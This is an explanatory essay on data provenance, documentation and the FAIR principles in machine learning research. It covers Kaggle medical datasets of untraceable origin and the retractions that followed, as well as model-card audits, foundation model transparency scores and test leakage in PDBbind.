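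This is a weak test, however. It measures changes in the yearly rate of improvement, so it could miss a single jump in the year a checklist was introduced. The share of papers with open data can't keep rising quickly once it reaches nine in ten, and ICML had only two years of papers after its checklist. At NeurIPS, which has the longest record, improvement sped up for five of the seven items. The share of NeurIPS papers that named their hardware rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 a year after it, which may be because researchers can answer the hardware question in one sentence. The study gives no good reason to think that checklists sped up improvement overall, but it doesn't show that they failed either.

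### Data "available on request"

Biomedical journals are a clearer example of documentation spreading faster than the practice it describes. Samuel and Mietchen (2026), in *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?*, used software to search more than 6.8 million open-access articles for data availability statements, in which researchers say where to find their data. The share of articles with a statement rose from about 2 per cent in 2011 to 68 per cent in 2025.

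In 2025, 173,474 articles had data availability statements offering data on request, nearly twice as many as the 94,697 that named a repository. Samuel and Mietchen cite two studies that tested such offers by emailing the researchers. Fewer than two in five requests succeeded in one study, and fewer than one in five in the other. An audit that accepted any statement would have counted all the articles offering data on request as successes. Samuel and Mietchen avoid this by scoring articles from 0 to 10, with 1 point for data on request and at least 8 for a named repository. But their score still depends on the wording of the statement, not on the data files.

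They also found that scores differed widely between fields. Structural biology and genomics, which have had specialist archives for decades, scored highest, and clinical research and public health scored lowest. Part of that gap comes from protecting patients' privacy, which is a good reason for it.

### Model cards with empty sections

A model card should describe a model's training data and intended use. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) collected every card on Hugging Face in July 2022 for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*. They found cards for only 39.6 per cent of the 55,280 models and 28.5 per cent of the 6,758 datasets.

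They then read a random sample of 378 model cards. A section on training data appeared in 57.7 per cent of them, but in 30.2 per cent of all cards the section was only a heading, so little more than a quarter had any text about training data. Ethical considerations appeared in one card (0.3 per cent). Among 321 dataset cards, 41 per cent had information about the licence and 18 per cent about who had produced the source data. Hugging Face has grown enormously since 2022, so these figures are out of date, but they show how much an audit's result depends on whether someone checks for text under the headings.

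A later audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), rated whether 100 Hugging Face model cards described each of 11 topics in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's design, its test results and the computing power it needs. About 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation and about 60 per cent mentioned bias, often superficially. Only about 20 per cent mentioned how to interpret the model's workings.

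The 100 cards used 947 different section names. Instructions for use appeared under 97 headings and the licence under eight. The FAIR principles address this problem through shared vocabularies (I2), and Mamirov and colleagues recommend publishing the main fields in a standard format that software can read. A language model can usually recognise that "How to use" and "Usage" mean the same thing, so the inconsistency matters less than it did.

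Both samples mix many kinds of model, so their percentages may not hold for models built for a particular science. If model documentation varies between fields as much as data sharing does, models for genetics could be much better documented than models for epidemiology.

### Research agents that release code but no trace

Some AI systems now carry out whole research projects, from the idea to the written paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public record of 24 such systems to see what a reviewer could inspect.

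| Released or disclosed | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Any method for checking that a finding is new | 9 of 24 (38%) |

An execution trace is a log of what the agent did. Suppose an agent trains 40 models on the pond data and writes a paper about the one with the lowest error. The best of 40 will look good partly by luck. A reviewer can learn from the agent's code that it can train many models, but needs the trace to see that it trained 40 this time and what happened to the other 39. In the terms of the FAIR principles for workflows, these teams have published the workflow without the run.

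Ding and colleagues did not test whether any of the released code works. One person did the main coding, and a second person recoded ten of the systems from their abstracts. They agreed 90 per cent of the time on released materials but only 60 per cent on how results were selected, so the 67 per cent in the table is a rough estimate.

### Commercial models with undisclosed training data

Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference between papers with industry authors and purely academic papers at the five AI conferences. But companies disclose much less about the models they sell, which many scientists use every day.

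*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. The fall is partly due to a harder test, as only nine indicators stayed the same. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Training data was among the weakest areas. On average, companies earned 31 per cent of the points for how they acquired their data and 15 per cent for its basic properties, such as its size, its languages and whether an outsider could reconstruct it. Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earned none of the points for basic properties. Releasing a model's weights didn't guarantee openness about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish their weights, but each earned only one of the five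 points for basic properties. These scores are for models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This is the most serious gap for scientists, because without that information nobody outside the company can rule out data leakage.

A company's overall score can hide all of this. In the *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI a score of about 80 per cent. They assessed a newer model than Wan and colleagues did, and assigned 45 of 100 points to risks and safety evaluation. The training dataset and its processing are together worth 13 points, so a company that disclosed nothing about either could still score 87.

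Companies have reasons not to disclose their training data, since copyright holders are suing several of them over it and competitors would like to know what it contains. Since January 2026, California has required makers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) finds the early summaries vague. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A biologist could not tell from that list whether the pond file was included. Orr argues that even a full inventory would not explain why a company chose some data and left out the rest.

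### What FAIR can do for users of closed models

Scientists can't make a commercial model's training data FAIR, but they can keep good records of how they use the model. Suppose a biologist has 2,000 scanned pages from a Victorian naturalist's notebooks and asks a commercial model to extract the frog counts. The biologist can deposit the scans, the prompt, the settings, the model's name and version, the date and every answer, and can check 200 random pages by hand. Because the scans show the correct counts, anyone who doubts an answer can check it without the training data, even after the company has withdrawn the model.

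If a biologist wants an AI model to estimate frog numbers in ponds that nobody has surveyed, testing it first on the twelve ponds with known counts could be misleading. That file is public, so the model may be repeating counts from its training data. A perfect FAIR record of the test would not show whether this had happened. A better test would use this summer's counts before the biologist publishes them. FAIR permits this because it does not require data to be open.

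Other problems have no such remedy. An outsider can't retrain a closed model, check whether its training data was lawfully obtained, or find the results that depend on a withdrawn dataset. Repeating a run may also become impossible. Six of the 13 companies in the index disclosed no protocol for versions, so a model may change without notice while keeping the same name. Metadata can remain available after the model is gone, as A2 requires for data, but readers still can't run the model. Scientists who need to know what a model was trained on can choose one with disclosed training data, such as IBM's Granite 3.3, though it may be less capable.

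### How automated FAIR scores work

Most of the audits above used criteria that their teams devised, whereas FAIR scoring tools apply the FAIR principles. *An Evaluation Framework for the FAIR Assessment tools in Open Science* (*An Evaluation Framework*, 2025) covers 22 of these tools, ranging from questionnaires that the data's owner fills in to nine fully automated tools.

An automated tool starts from a dataset's DOI or web address. It opens the landing page, the web page that describes the dataset, and looks for metadata that software can read. It may also query outside registries. It then runs a fixed set of tests and combines the results. F-UJI, which Lin and colleagues used, has 16 metrics in the version that Samuel and Mietchen ran.

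The scoring formula can be very simple. Chen and Pai (2026), in *AgentFAIR*, give each of 13 sub-principles a mark from 0 to 3 (they leave out A1 and R1, which are general headings for more specific requirements). The overall score is:

score = 100 × (sum of the 13 marks) ÷ (3 × 13)

For provenance, a dataset scores 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information, 2 for a clear account of how the data were derived and 3 for a structured, machine-readable record. The 13 criteria count equally, so a dataset with no provenance information loses only 3 of the 39 marks, or about 8 per cent.

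### Why the tools give different scores

Chen and Pai ran existing FAIR scoring tools on 50 geographical datasets from ten repositories and put the results on a scale of 0 to 100. For the average dataset, the standard deviation between tools was 15 points, roughly what you would get if two tools gave a score of 56 and two gave 84. For the dataset where the scores varied most, it was 30.3 points. A funder that set a pass mark of 70 could accept or reject the same dataset depending on which tool it used.

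Scores vary partly because the tools put the principles into practice differently. *FAIR EVA* (2023), which introduced another tool, describes F-UJI as thorough on reusability, while the FAIR Evaluator tool concentrates on interoperability. Web pages also cause some of the variation. A tool may fail to read a page that builds its content with JavaScript, and will then mark the metadata as missing. *The Dataset Friction Framework* (2026) describes an open dataset from the German weather service that got only 42 per cent from F-UJI. The score did not reflect how well the service looked after its data, because the service's defences against bots had interfered with the tool.

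Chen and Pai are promoting their own tool, which, like Campolongo and colleagues' evaluator, uses language models to rate metadata. On 15 datasets, it gave the same mark as the majority of human experts in 82 per cent of judgements. The experts did not fully agree with each other (0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so better software won't remove all the variation.

### A dataset that scores 87 per cent

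Even if every tool gave the same score, the total could mislead. Suppose a student merges 40,000 frog records from various websites and uploads them to a repository. A tool gives one point for each of the 15 FAIR requirements. The dataset has a DOI, good keywords, a standard licence and proper species names, and it scores 13. It fails on links to other data (I3) and on provenance (R1.2). A museum's frog records also score 13, but fail on different requirements.

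| | The student's merged records | The museum's records |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements failed | I3 (links to other data) and R1.2 (provenance) | F4 (searchable index) and I2 (shared vocabularies) |
| Score | 13 of 15, or 87% | 13 of 15, or 87% |
| Problem for a modeller | Nobody can tell where the records came from | The records are hard to find, and the species names need matching by hand |

A modeller who hears about the museum's records can fix the species names in an afternoon, but there is no comparable fix for the student's dataset. It may include the 300 Fahrenheit readings from the withdrawn pond survey, or data from the same ponds the modeller plans to use to test the model. The student may also have had no right to license other people's records, which would make the licence invalid, but the dataset still gets a point for its licence field.

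A journal could address this by requiring provenance instead of a minimum score, but someone would still have to read what the student wrote. If the student adds "compiled from various online sources", a lenient tool may count that as provenance and raise the score to 93 per cent.

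## Cases in which models were built on data of unknown origin

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many medical research teams trained AI models to recognise the disease in images of the lungs. According to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, a review of 415 of these studies found that only 62 passed two checklists for quality and reproducibility. The reviewers concluded that none of those 62 models was fit for medical use, although clinics were already using two of them. Sixteen of the 62 studies had used images of children's lungs as the healthy examples without mentioning it, then tested the models on adults with COVID-19, so the models had in effect learned to tell children from adults. Some other studies did not specify where their data came from.

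Listing the patients' ages would have exposed the first mistake. When a dataset has no stated source, readers can't tell what kind of mistake to look for.

### Two tables of untraceable patients

Kaggle is a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a dataset for others to train models on. Alexander Gibson found two popular tables of patient records on the site while looking for data for a doctorate at Queensland University of Technology in Australia. Gibson wondered where the records had come from and found "no information at all", according to *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, a report by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers. This search led to *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, a study by Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) in *BMC Medicine*.

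The Stroke Prediction Dataset lists each person's age, sex, blood glucose, smoking status and other details, and whether they had a stroke. Its description, reproduced on a web page called *Stroke Data*, gives the data's origin only as "(Confidential Source)", followed by an instruction to use the data for educational purposes only. *Description of Diabetes Prediction* reproduces the description of the Diabetes Prediction Dataset, which presents the data as coming from patients and suggests that healthcare professionals could use them to identify people at risk and plan treatment. That description does not name a hospital, a country or a year.

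Gibson and colleagues checked both tables against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. The items concern provenance, such as the source of the data, when and in what setting they were collected, who the participants were and how missing values were handled. Both tables scored 0 out of 9, the university announced (QUT, 2026). Ordinary studies can meet at least some of these items. In *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk*, a review of seven studies, overall adherence to TRIPOD+AI was only 58.9 per cent, but all seven met both items under the heading "Data".

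There were also signs that the patients might not exist. The tables contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, whereas real clinics rarely have every measurement for every patient. In *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure about the study, an AI researcher and an emergency physician discuss another oddity, the lack of a strong association between blood glucose and HbA1c, a test that reflects glucose levels over about three months. People with a high result on one usually have a high result on the other.

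None of this is proof, because somebody may have removed or filled in incomplete records without saying so, as the podcast's hosts point out. Missing values are also easy to fake. The *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset*, which is openly labelled as artificial, contains 50,000 records that its maker generated with GPT-4o to imitate the Kaggle table. It includes some missing values so that users can practise dealing with them.

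The study's wording became more cautious between versions. The February 2026 preprint, quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026), described the data as "likely to be simulated or fabricated". The abstract in *BMC Medicine* states only that nobody could verify the data's authenticity. That uncertainty is enough to rule the tables out for medicine. Researchers usually test a model on rows held back from the same table. If somebody invented the table, a model can do very well on those rows by learning the rules that generated them. The duplicated rows may also cause data leakage, which would raise the scores further.

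### From a Kaggle page to a heart clinic

The preprint counted 124 published papers with models built on one or both tables, and the journal version counts 125. News reports from before June 2026 therefore give the lower number. The difference doesn't affect the conclusions.

The papers came from 32 countries. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, an Australian medical news report, 67 per cent of the stroke papers and 80 per cent of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Eleven of the models became tools with a user interface, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when the study was published.

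Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three other models had reached clinical practice. Retraction Watch describes three papers that seem to be about these models. One reports that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had correctly diagnosed a stroke, and the third that the researchers were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. These are the researchers' own statements, and the first describes a plan, so they don't establish how much any doctor relied on a prediction. Neither QUT nor Retraction Watch mentions any harm to a patient.

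Another of the models is cited in a medical device patent held by Caltech and the University of Southern California, though this doesn't mean that the device contains the model. No policy document cited any of the papers, but 86 review articles did. Adrian Barnett, a statistician and co-author of the study, calls this "a kind of laundering", because few readers of a review check the data behind each paper in it. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, shows how easily this can happen. Ten of the articles it reviewed used data from Kaggle, while three used electronic health records and two used disease registries. Its passage on datasets doesn't cover where the Kaggle data came from.

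Researchers also treated the popularity of the stroke table as evidence that it was sound. In *Unlocking stroke prediction*, Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues called it a "well-known secondary dataset" and concluded that they did not need ethical approval. Their data statement says it links to a dataset on diabetes among the Pima people, but the link leads to the stroke table. When Gibson and Barnett raised concerns about another paper, its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 articles that had used the same data. In July 2026, researchers justified using the table in a new preprint by saying that it had appeared in more than 100 research articles. They took that figure from the study that had warned against using the table, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

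### Seven retractions and Kaggle's reply

The journal *Scientific Reports* began retracting papers in April 2026. The first notices include the *Retraction Note* (2026) for El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues and the *Retraction Note* (2026) for Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues. In both, the editors said the authors could give no further information about the provenance or accuracy of the stroke data. Later notices, such as the *Retraction Note* (2026) for Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi and the *Retraction Note* (2026) for Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues, refer to data whose "provenance and validity cannot be confirmed".

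The editors retracted the four papers because nobody could show that the patients were real. They did not have to prove that anyone had invented a patient, which puts the burden of proof on the people making the medical claim. Of the 19 researchers who wrote them, two agreed with the retraction, 11 disagreed and six did not reply.

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the 125 papers that used the tables, or about 6 per cent. Some of the rest were under investigation. Springer Nature, which publishes *Scientific Reports*, had published 11 of the papers the preprint counted, MDPI another 11 and Elsevier nine. All three publishers told Retraction Watch that they were investigating or would do so.

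Kaggle left both tables online. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site and that such datasets are meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical research or decisions. This is partly right, because a student comparing two algorithms needs only a table that both can run on, and synthetic data are enough for that. But the diabetes table's description claimed that the patients were real and invited clinical use, so a researcher who believed it and used the table that way was using it as described. The reply also leaves open whether the tables are synthetic, since Kaggle relies on uploaders to describe their own data.

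### Photographs of celebrities and children

Gibson and Barnett later found a worse dataset by searching Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke". A paper in *Scientific Reports* described a system for detecting strokes from people's faces. One of its two training sets was a Kaggle collection of 1,024 images, supposedly of different patients, in a folder named "droopy". It included George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, some of them several times, along with children and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that isn't caused by a stroke. Smut Clyde (2026), *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, a scathing post by a pseudonymous blogger who writes about research fraud, quotes the uploader as saying that the pictures were "collected from google images" for an experiment in generating images.

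Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, and Kaggle did nothing. Barnett then matched four of the photographs to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* and alerted the journal, which complained about copyright. Kaggle had removed the dataset by July 2026. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper on 29 June, but at least two other papers published in 2026 used the images.

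In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children from the web, labelled half of them autistic and half not, and uploaded them to Kaggle. Researchers used them to train neural networks to recognise autism, which doctors diagnose from behaviour. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks on ‘bonkers’ dataset*, nobody can confirm whether any child in the collection has autism, and the families probably never agreed to this use.

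Unlike the two tables, this dataset had a provenance statement. Piosenka wrote that the photographs came from "websites devoted to the subject of autism". As far as anyone knows, this was true, and it was a good reason not to use the photographs. At least 90 publications still cited some version of the collection.

Kaggle had removed the original by May 2022 for breaking its terms of service, but Piosenka put the files on Google Drive and other users uploaded copies. Smut Clyde describes one copy that had grown to 3,374 images. The journal *Heliyon* attached an expression of concern to a paper based on a version of the photographs, and its authors replied that they hadn't known about the problems. The kind of search that the pond survey's curators relied on misses papers that cite copies like these, unless the copy's record links back to the original.

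Springer Nature reviewed its publications and decided to retract 38. It removed the text of all but one, leaving the title, authors, DOI and retraction note. Nearly all of this was complete by March 2026, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted*. The engineering association IEEE put expressions of concern on 25 articles, and Elsevier and PLOS retracted some of theirs. Dozens of papers from other publishers still carried no warning.

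### How the datasets compare with the FAIR requirements

The stroke and diabetes tables did quite well on the parts of FAIR that help people obtain data. The ratings below are lenient.

| Requirement | What the two tables offered | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier (F1, F3) | A unique web address, which works for as long as Kaggle keeps the page | Partly |
| Description and searchable index (F2, F4) | A clear title and list of columns, on a site with 28 million users | Yes |
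| Retrieval by a standard protocol (A1, A1.1, A1.2) | Download over the web | Yes |
| Metadata that outlive the data (A2) | No sign of a guarantee | No |
| Formal language and shared vocabularies (I1, I2) | Column names explained in ordinary prose | Barely |
| Links to related data (I3) | None in the descriptions | No |
| Accurate and relevant attributes (R1) | What the columns mean, but nothing about how anyone collected the data | Barely |
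| Licence (R1.1) | For the stroke table, "Use only for educational purposes" | Partly |
| Provenance (R1.2) | "Confidential Source" for one table and no source for the other | No |
| Standards of the field (R1.3) | None of the nine TRIPOD+AI items | No |

The failures on interoperability did little to deter anyone, because a small table opens in any software and most people can guess what "bmi" means. They could still have caused errors, because neither description gives a unit for blood glucose. The two common units differ by a factor of about 18, so a clinic that entered its readings in the wrong one would get meaningless results.

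The droopy images are the better test of A2 because Kaggle has deleted them. Their page now shows a "404" error with no explanation, so a doctor checking what a stroke detector was trained on, or a researcher who still has a copy of the folder, won't learn there that the pictures included film stars. The editors of *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper partly because they could no longer verify the dataset through its original source. For the autism papers, Springer Nature left a public record of each deleted work, which is much closer to what A2 requires of a data repository.

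The tables' worst failure was on provenance. It affected more papers than it would have if the tables had stayed on somebody's laptop, because they were so easy to find and download. Code & Cure's hosts mention about 290,000 downloads. Like the student's frog records, the tables could still be given FAIR points for access.

### What would have stopped the papers

A compulsory provenance field would probably have prevented very few of these cases. The stroke table's uploader could have typed "Confidential Source", and the makers of the two photograph collections did disclose that they had taken the pictures from the web. Some of the papers' authors gave their own accounts of where the data came from. According to Retraction Watch, the same stroke data were attributed to clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, and electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. At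 most one of these accounts can be fully true, and Barnett thinks most of the authors are "clearly lying". A stricter form might have produced more answers like these.

The box would still have helped honest readers. *Scientific Reports* and its reviewers could easily overlook a missing box, but they might have hesitated over one marked "unknown". Some researchers do respond properly to missing information. *A Compensatory-Topology and Relay-Gating Graph Network for multimodal stroke rehabilitation assessment* uses public recordings of 128 people doing exercises. Its authors point out that the repository reports ethical approval from a university in Bangladesh but gives no verifiable approval number, and they limit their clinical claims because so much information about the patients is missing.

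People have to check whether an entry is true. Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, contrasts Kaggle with the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada, whose full-time staff validate all new data before uploading them. Kaggle hosts more than 550,000 datasets, and checking them all at an hour each would take one person about 300 years of full-time work, though Kaggle could start with the most downloaded medical ones. Confidential sources can be checked too, because a hospital can confirm to a repository or an editor that it supplied the data and still not be named publicly.

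Some checks take much less effort than that. For example, anyone who opened the "droopy" folder would have seen Rambo in it. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that more than a dozen papers since 2023 claim to predict blood type from fingerprints. According to the article, researchers have pointed out that the fingerprint images the papers seem to rely on never came with blood types. A reviewer could have found this by reading the dataset's description.

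It also helps if the data have a known owner. *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (Wolsink, 2026) describes three papers that tested models for detecting lies from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The papers listed Wolsink's open dataset as one of their two sources, but it contains no EEG recordings. A retraction decision followed three days after Wolsink commented publicly. It came quickly partly because the error was simple, and Wolsink had to notice the papers first. Nobody could report a similar error about the stroke table, because no identifiable person can say what it contains.

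The most effective safeguard would have been for journals to refuse papers that didn't document where their data came from. The editors of *Scientific Reports* eventually asked the authors where the stroke data came from, and in at least two cases the authors couldn't tell them. A single email asking the same question before publication would have stopped both papers. Gibson and colleagues recommend that journals and repositories make this kind of reporting mandatory, and some funders and publishers already have rules on data. Felix Ritchie, who helped to develop a widely used framework for safe access to data, told Dominy that researchers who don't use a validated dataset should not get published. Dominy also suggests that registries could protect validated data with a blockchain, but a blockchain, like a checksum, can't show that the patients in a file exist.

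A total ban would also block some harmless work. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that it is not known whether its 1,000 records come from real patients, a simulation or a mixture. The paper uses the data as a benchmark for comparing methods, which is roughly what Kaggle recommends. A sensible rule would allow such a paper but reject any that offered the same model to doctors. However, because the title refers to disease prediction, a hurried reviewer might miss the caveat and add the paper to a table of clinical models.

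Gibson, Barnett and the other critics found these datasets because they looked suspicious, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. They also can't show how often a good provenance record prevents a bad paper, though the autism photographs had a truthful record that didn't prevent one. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out, as Barnett put it to Retraction Watch, "is this an enormous problem, or were we just unlucky". The audit should give a first estimate of how many of the site's datasets are fit for medical research. To measure how well provenance records prevent bad papers, researchers would also need a second group of equally popular datasets with verified origins, and would have to count how many papers based on each group turned out to be wrong.

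## Cases in which well-documented data did not prevent error or harm

Nobody could trace the patients in the stroke and diabetes tables, and the models built on them were, unsurprisingly, unreliable. But well-documented data can also lead to inflated claims, weak papers and breaches of trust. In some of these cases the records helped people find the fault, and in others the fault was in something that records don't cover.

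### What AlphaFold learned from

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) shows how consistent records can help AI. Since 1971 it has collected the three-dimensional protein structures that researchers determine, each with its own identifier and in a standard format. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these entries to predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

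*The missing link in FAIR data policy* (Poveda, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) attributes AlphaFold's success to decades of work on consistent, machine-readable records. AlphaFold used the Protein Data Bank for structures and UniProt, a database maintained by expert curators, for protein sequences, so it did not have to search through laboratory reports or general repositories. Stable identifiers connect the two databases, which lets software match a sequence to its structure. Without this consistency, thousands of laboratories would each have used their own labels and units, creating the same problem as the pond file's "temp" column.

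Most of the team work at the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which helps to run UniProt, and they want funders to reserve about 1 per cent of research budgets for databases like these. Their account of AlphaFold is still convincing, because there was no comparable collection to train it on. It is less clear how much FAIR contributed. The PDB is 45 years older than the FAIR principles, and its paid staff check what researchers submit. Poveda and colleagues argue that individual laboratories can't be expected to do this work well, so AlphaFold's success supports professional curation at least as much as it supports FAIR.

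AlphaFold also had an unusually good test. In 2020 it was tested in CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that are not yet public, so the answers could not have been in its training data. Many later models trained on the same archive were tested without this safeguard.

### How a test can leak without sharing a single row

Drug designers want to know how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, will bind to a protein. The PDBbind dataset contains 19,443 structures from the Protein Data Bank in which a ligand is attached to a protein, each with a measured binding strength. Researchers usually train a model on PDBbind to predict binding strength, then test it on a separate benchmark called CASF, whose 2016 version has 285 of these protein–ligand complexes.

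Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, found that removing the 285 test complexes from the training data was not enough to keep the test fair. For 49 per cent of the test complexes, the training data still contained a complex with a similar protein, a similar ligand in a similar position, and a similar binding strength.

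This is a form of data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, a 2023 survey by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected the errors in models that predict civil wars, complex machine learning did no better than much older statistical methods.

The frog model with the random split had the same fault. To see how much near-matches can distort a score, suppose a simpler model estimates the number of frogs in a pond by copying the count from the most similar training record. The modellers test it on six ponds, and for three of them the training data include a count from the same pond a week earlier.

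| Test pond | True count | Estimate with the earlier counts in training | Error | Estimate without them | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 41 (same pond) | 1 | 28 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 (same pond) | 2 | 21 | 9 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 (same pond) | 0 | 37 | 12 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| 6 | 22 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 12 |
| Average error | | | 6 | | 11 |

The published error would be 6 frogs. When the modellers remove the three earlier counts, the model has to rely on other ponds every time, and its error rises to 11. Guessing 23 for every pond would give an error of about 9. The leak therefore made the model look more accurate than a constant guess when it is actually less accurate. A search for duplicate rows would not have found the leak, because the two weeks' counts are separate records with different dates.

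### Scores before and after the correction

Graber and colleagues wrote a program that compares protein-ligand complexes by protein shape, ligand chemistry, ligand position and binding strength. They used it to remove 711 training complexes that were too similar to test complexes, and another 1,451 that were too similar to other training complexes. They then trained models separately on the original data and on the corrected version, called PDBbind CleanSplit, and tested both sets of models on the 2016 benchmark.

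| Method | Error with the original training data | Error with the corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Pafnucy, a model from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the team's own model | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS with all information about the protein removed | 1.424 | 1.572 |
| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |

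The errors are root-mean-square errors on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means the predicted binding strength is wrong by a factor of ten. Pafnucy's error therefore corresponds to a factor of about 11 with the original data and about 30 with the corrected data.

The correction also reversed the ranking of the two models. With the leak, Pafnucy had the best score of any model that Graber and colleagues knew had been tested on the full benchmark, so a drug designer choosing by published accuracy would have picked it over GEMS. GenScore, another recent model, had a much smaller relative drop in performance and ranked between the two, with an error of 1.362.

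The third row of the table shows that GEMS made fairly good predictions without any information about the protein, even though binding depends on both the protein and the ligand. With the original data, this version was more accurate than the scoring function of AutoDock Vina, a widely used conventional program. It had learned which ligands tend to have high values in PDBbind, which is of little use to somebody designing a ligand for a new protein.

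Graber and colleagues have good evidence that the scores did not fall simply because the corrected training set is smaller. They tested GEMS on the 144 benchmark complexes that had no close match even in the original data. Its error on these unfamiliar complexes was 1.483 after training on the original data and 1.367 after training on the smaller, corrected set. However, GEMS is their own model, and they redesigned it after an early version did badly on the corrected data, so comparisons by other groups will be more reliable.

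The lower scores also don't suit every purpose. They are more relevant to a company working on a newly discovered protein, which won't have similar complexes for a model to learn from, than to one working on a well-studied protein, which may have plenty, as in the original test.

### How the records helped

The FAIR principles were never meant to guarantee valid models, and good records made this fault possible to find. Every complex in PDBbind has an identifier, a structure in a standard format and a measured value, so Graber and colleagues could compare about 189 million pairs by computer. Nobody could run such a check on a table whose only stated source is "Confidential Source". The comparison showed, for example, that the test complex 1P1N and the training complex 3U92 have identical binding pockets, although they share only 53 per cent of their sequence.

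The identifiers alone would not have revealed the match, since 1P1N and 3U92 are separate, correctly labelled entries. Somebody also had to think of looking for it. Pafnucy dates from 2018, and Graber and colleagues cite a 2020 paper that had already found that models performed well with one of the two binding partners missing. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) proposed a different corrected split two years before CleanSplit. Other researchers are now adopting these corrections. *GRIPHIN*, a recent model for the same task, reports results on both corrected splits, and *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models* also uses a leak-proof split.

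The missing records in this case were mostly about models. Graber and colleagues tried to retrain the best published models, but most lacked public code or training instructions, came with code that could only run the finished model, or used training data that nobody else could get. They succeeded with two. The true accuracy of the others on unfamiliar complexes is still in doubt, even though the underlying protein data are excellent.

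CleanSplit, itself a correction, also had to be corrected. According to the data page for *GEMS* (2025), version 2 improved the chemical similarity scores, and this slightly changed the set of complexes in CleanSplit. A researcher who cites CleanSplit without a version omits the same information as the makers of model B, but here readers can at least see from the version history that the omission matters.

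### Accurate records of the wrong sample

Another fault of PDBbind is visible in its records. According to *Redefining the task of bioactivity prediction*, datasets derived from it typically include only one ligand for each protein, so a model can score well by learning the usual range of values for each protein. But chemists normally need to find which of hundreds of candidate ligands binds best to a single protein, and a model that predicts roughly the same value for all of them can't help with that.

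DAVIS, another popular dataset for predicting protein-ligand binding, left out many of the modified proteins that occur in nature. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards precision protein-ligand affinity prediction benchmark*, say that models overfit to such simplified data, and they added 4,032 pairs involving modified proteins. Biryukov, Choudhary and Bazhirov (2026), in *M-CODE*, remark that materials science datasets consist largely of idealised crystals, while the performance of real materials often depends on surfaces and defects. They state this as background and don't measure its effect on models.

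UK Biobank holds detailed health records on half a million volunteers, about one in twenty of the people it invited. The volunteers were healthier and lived in less deprived areas than the general population. The biobank's researchers have published this comparison, so the bias is well documented. A model that uses these records to estimate how common a disease is will still give too low a figure for the general population.

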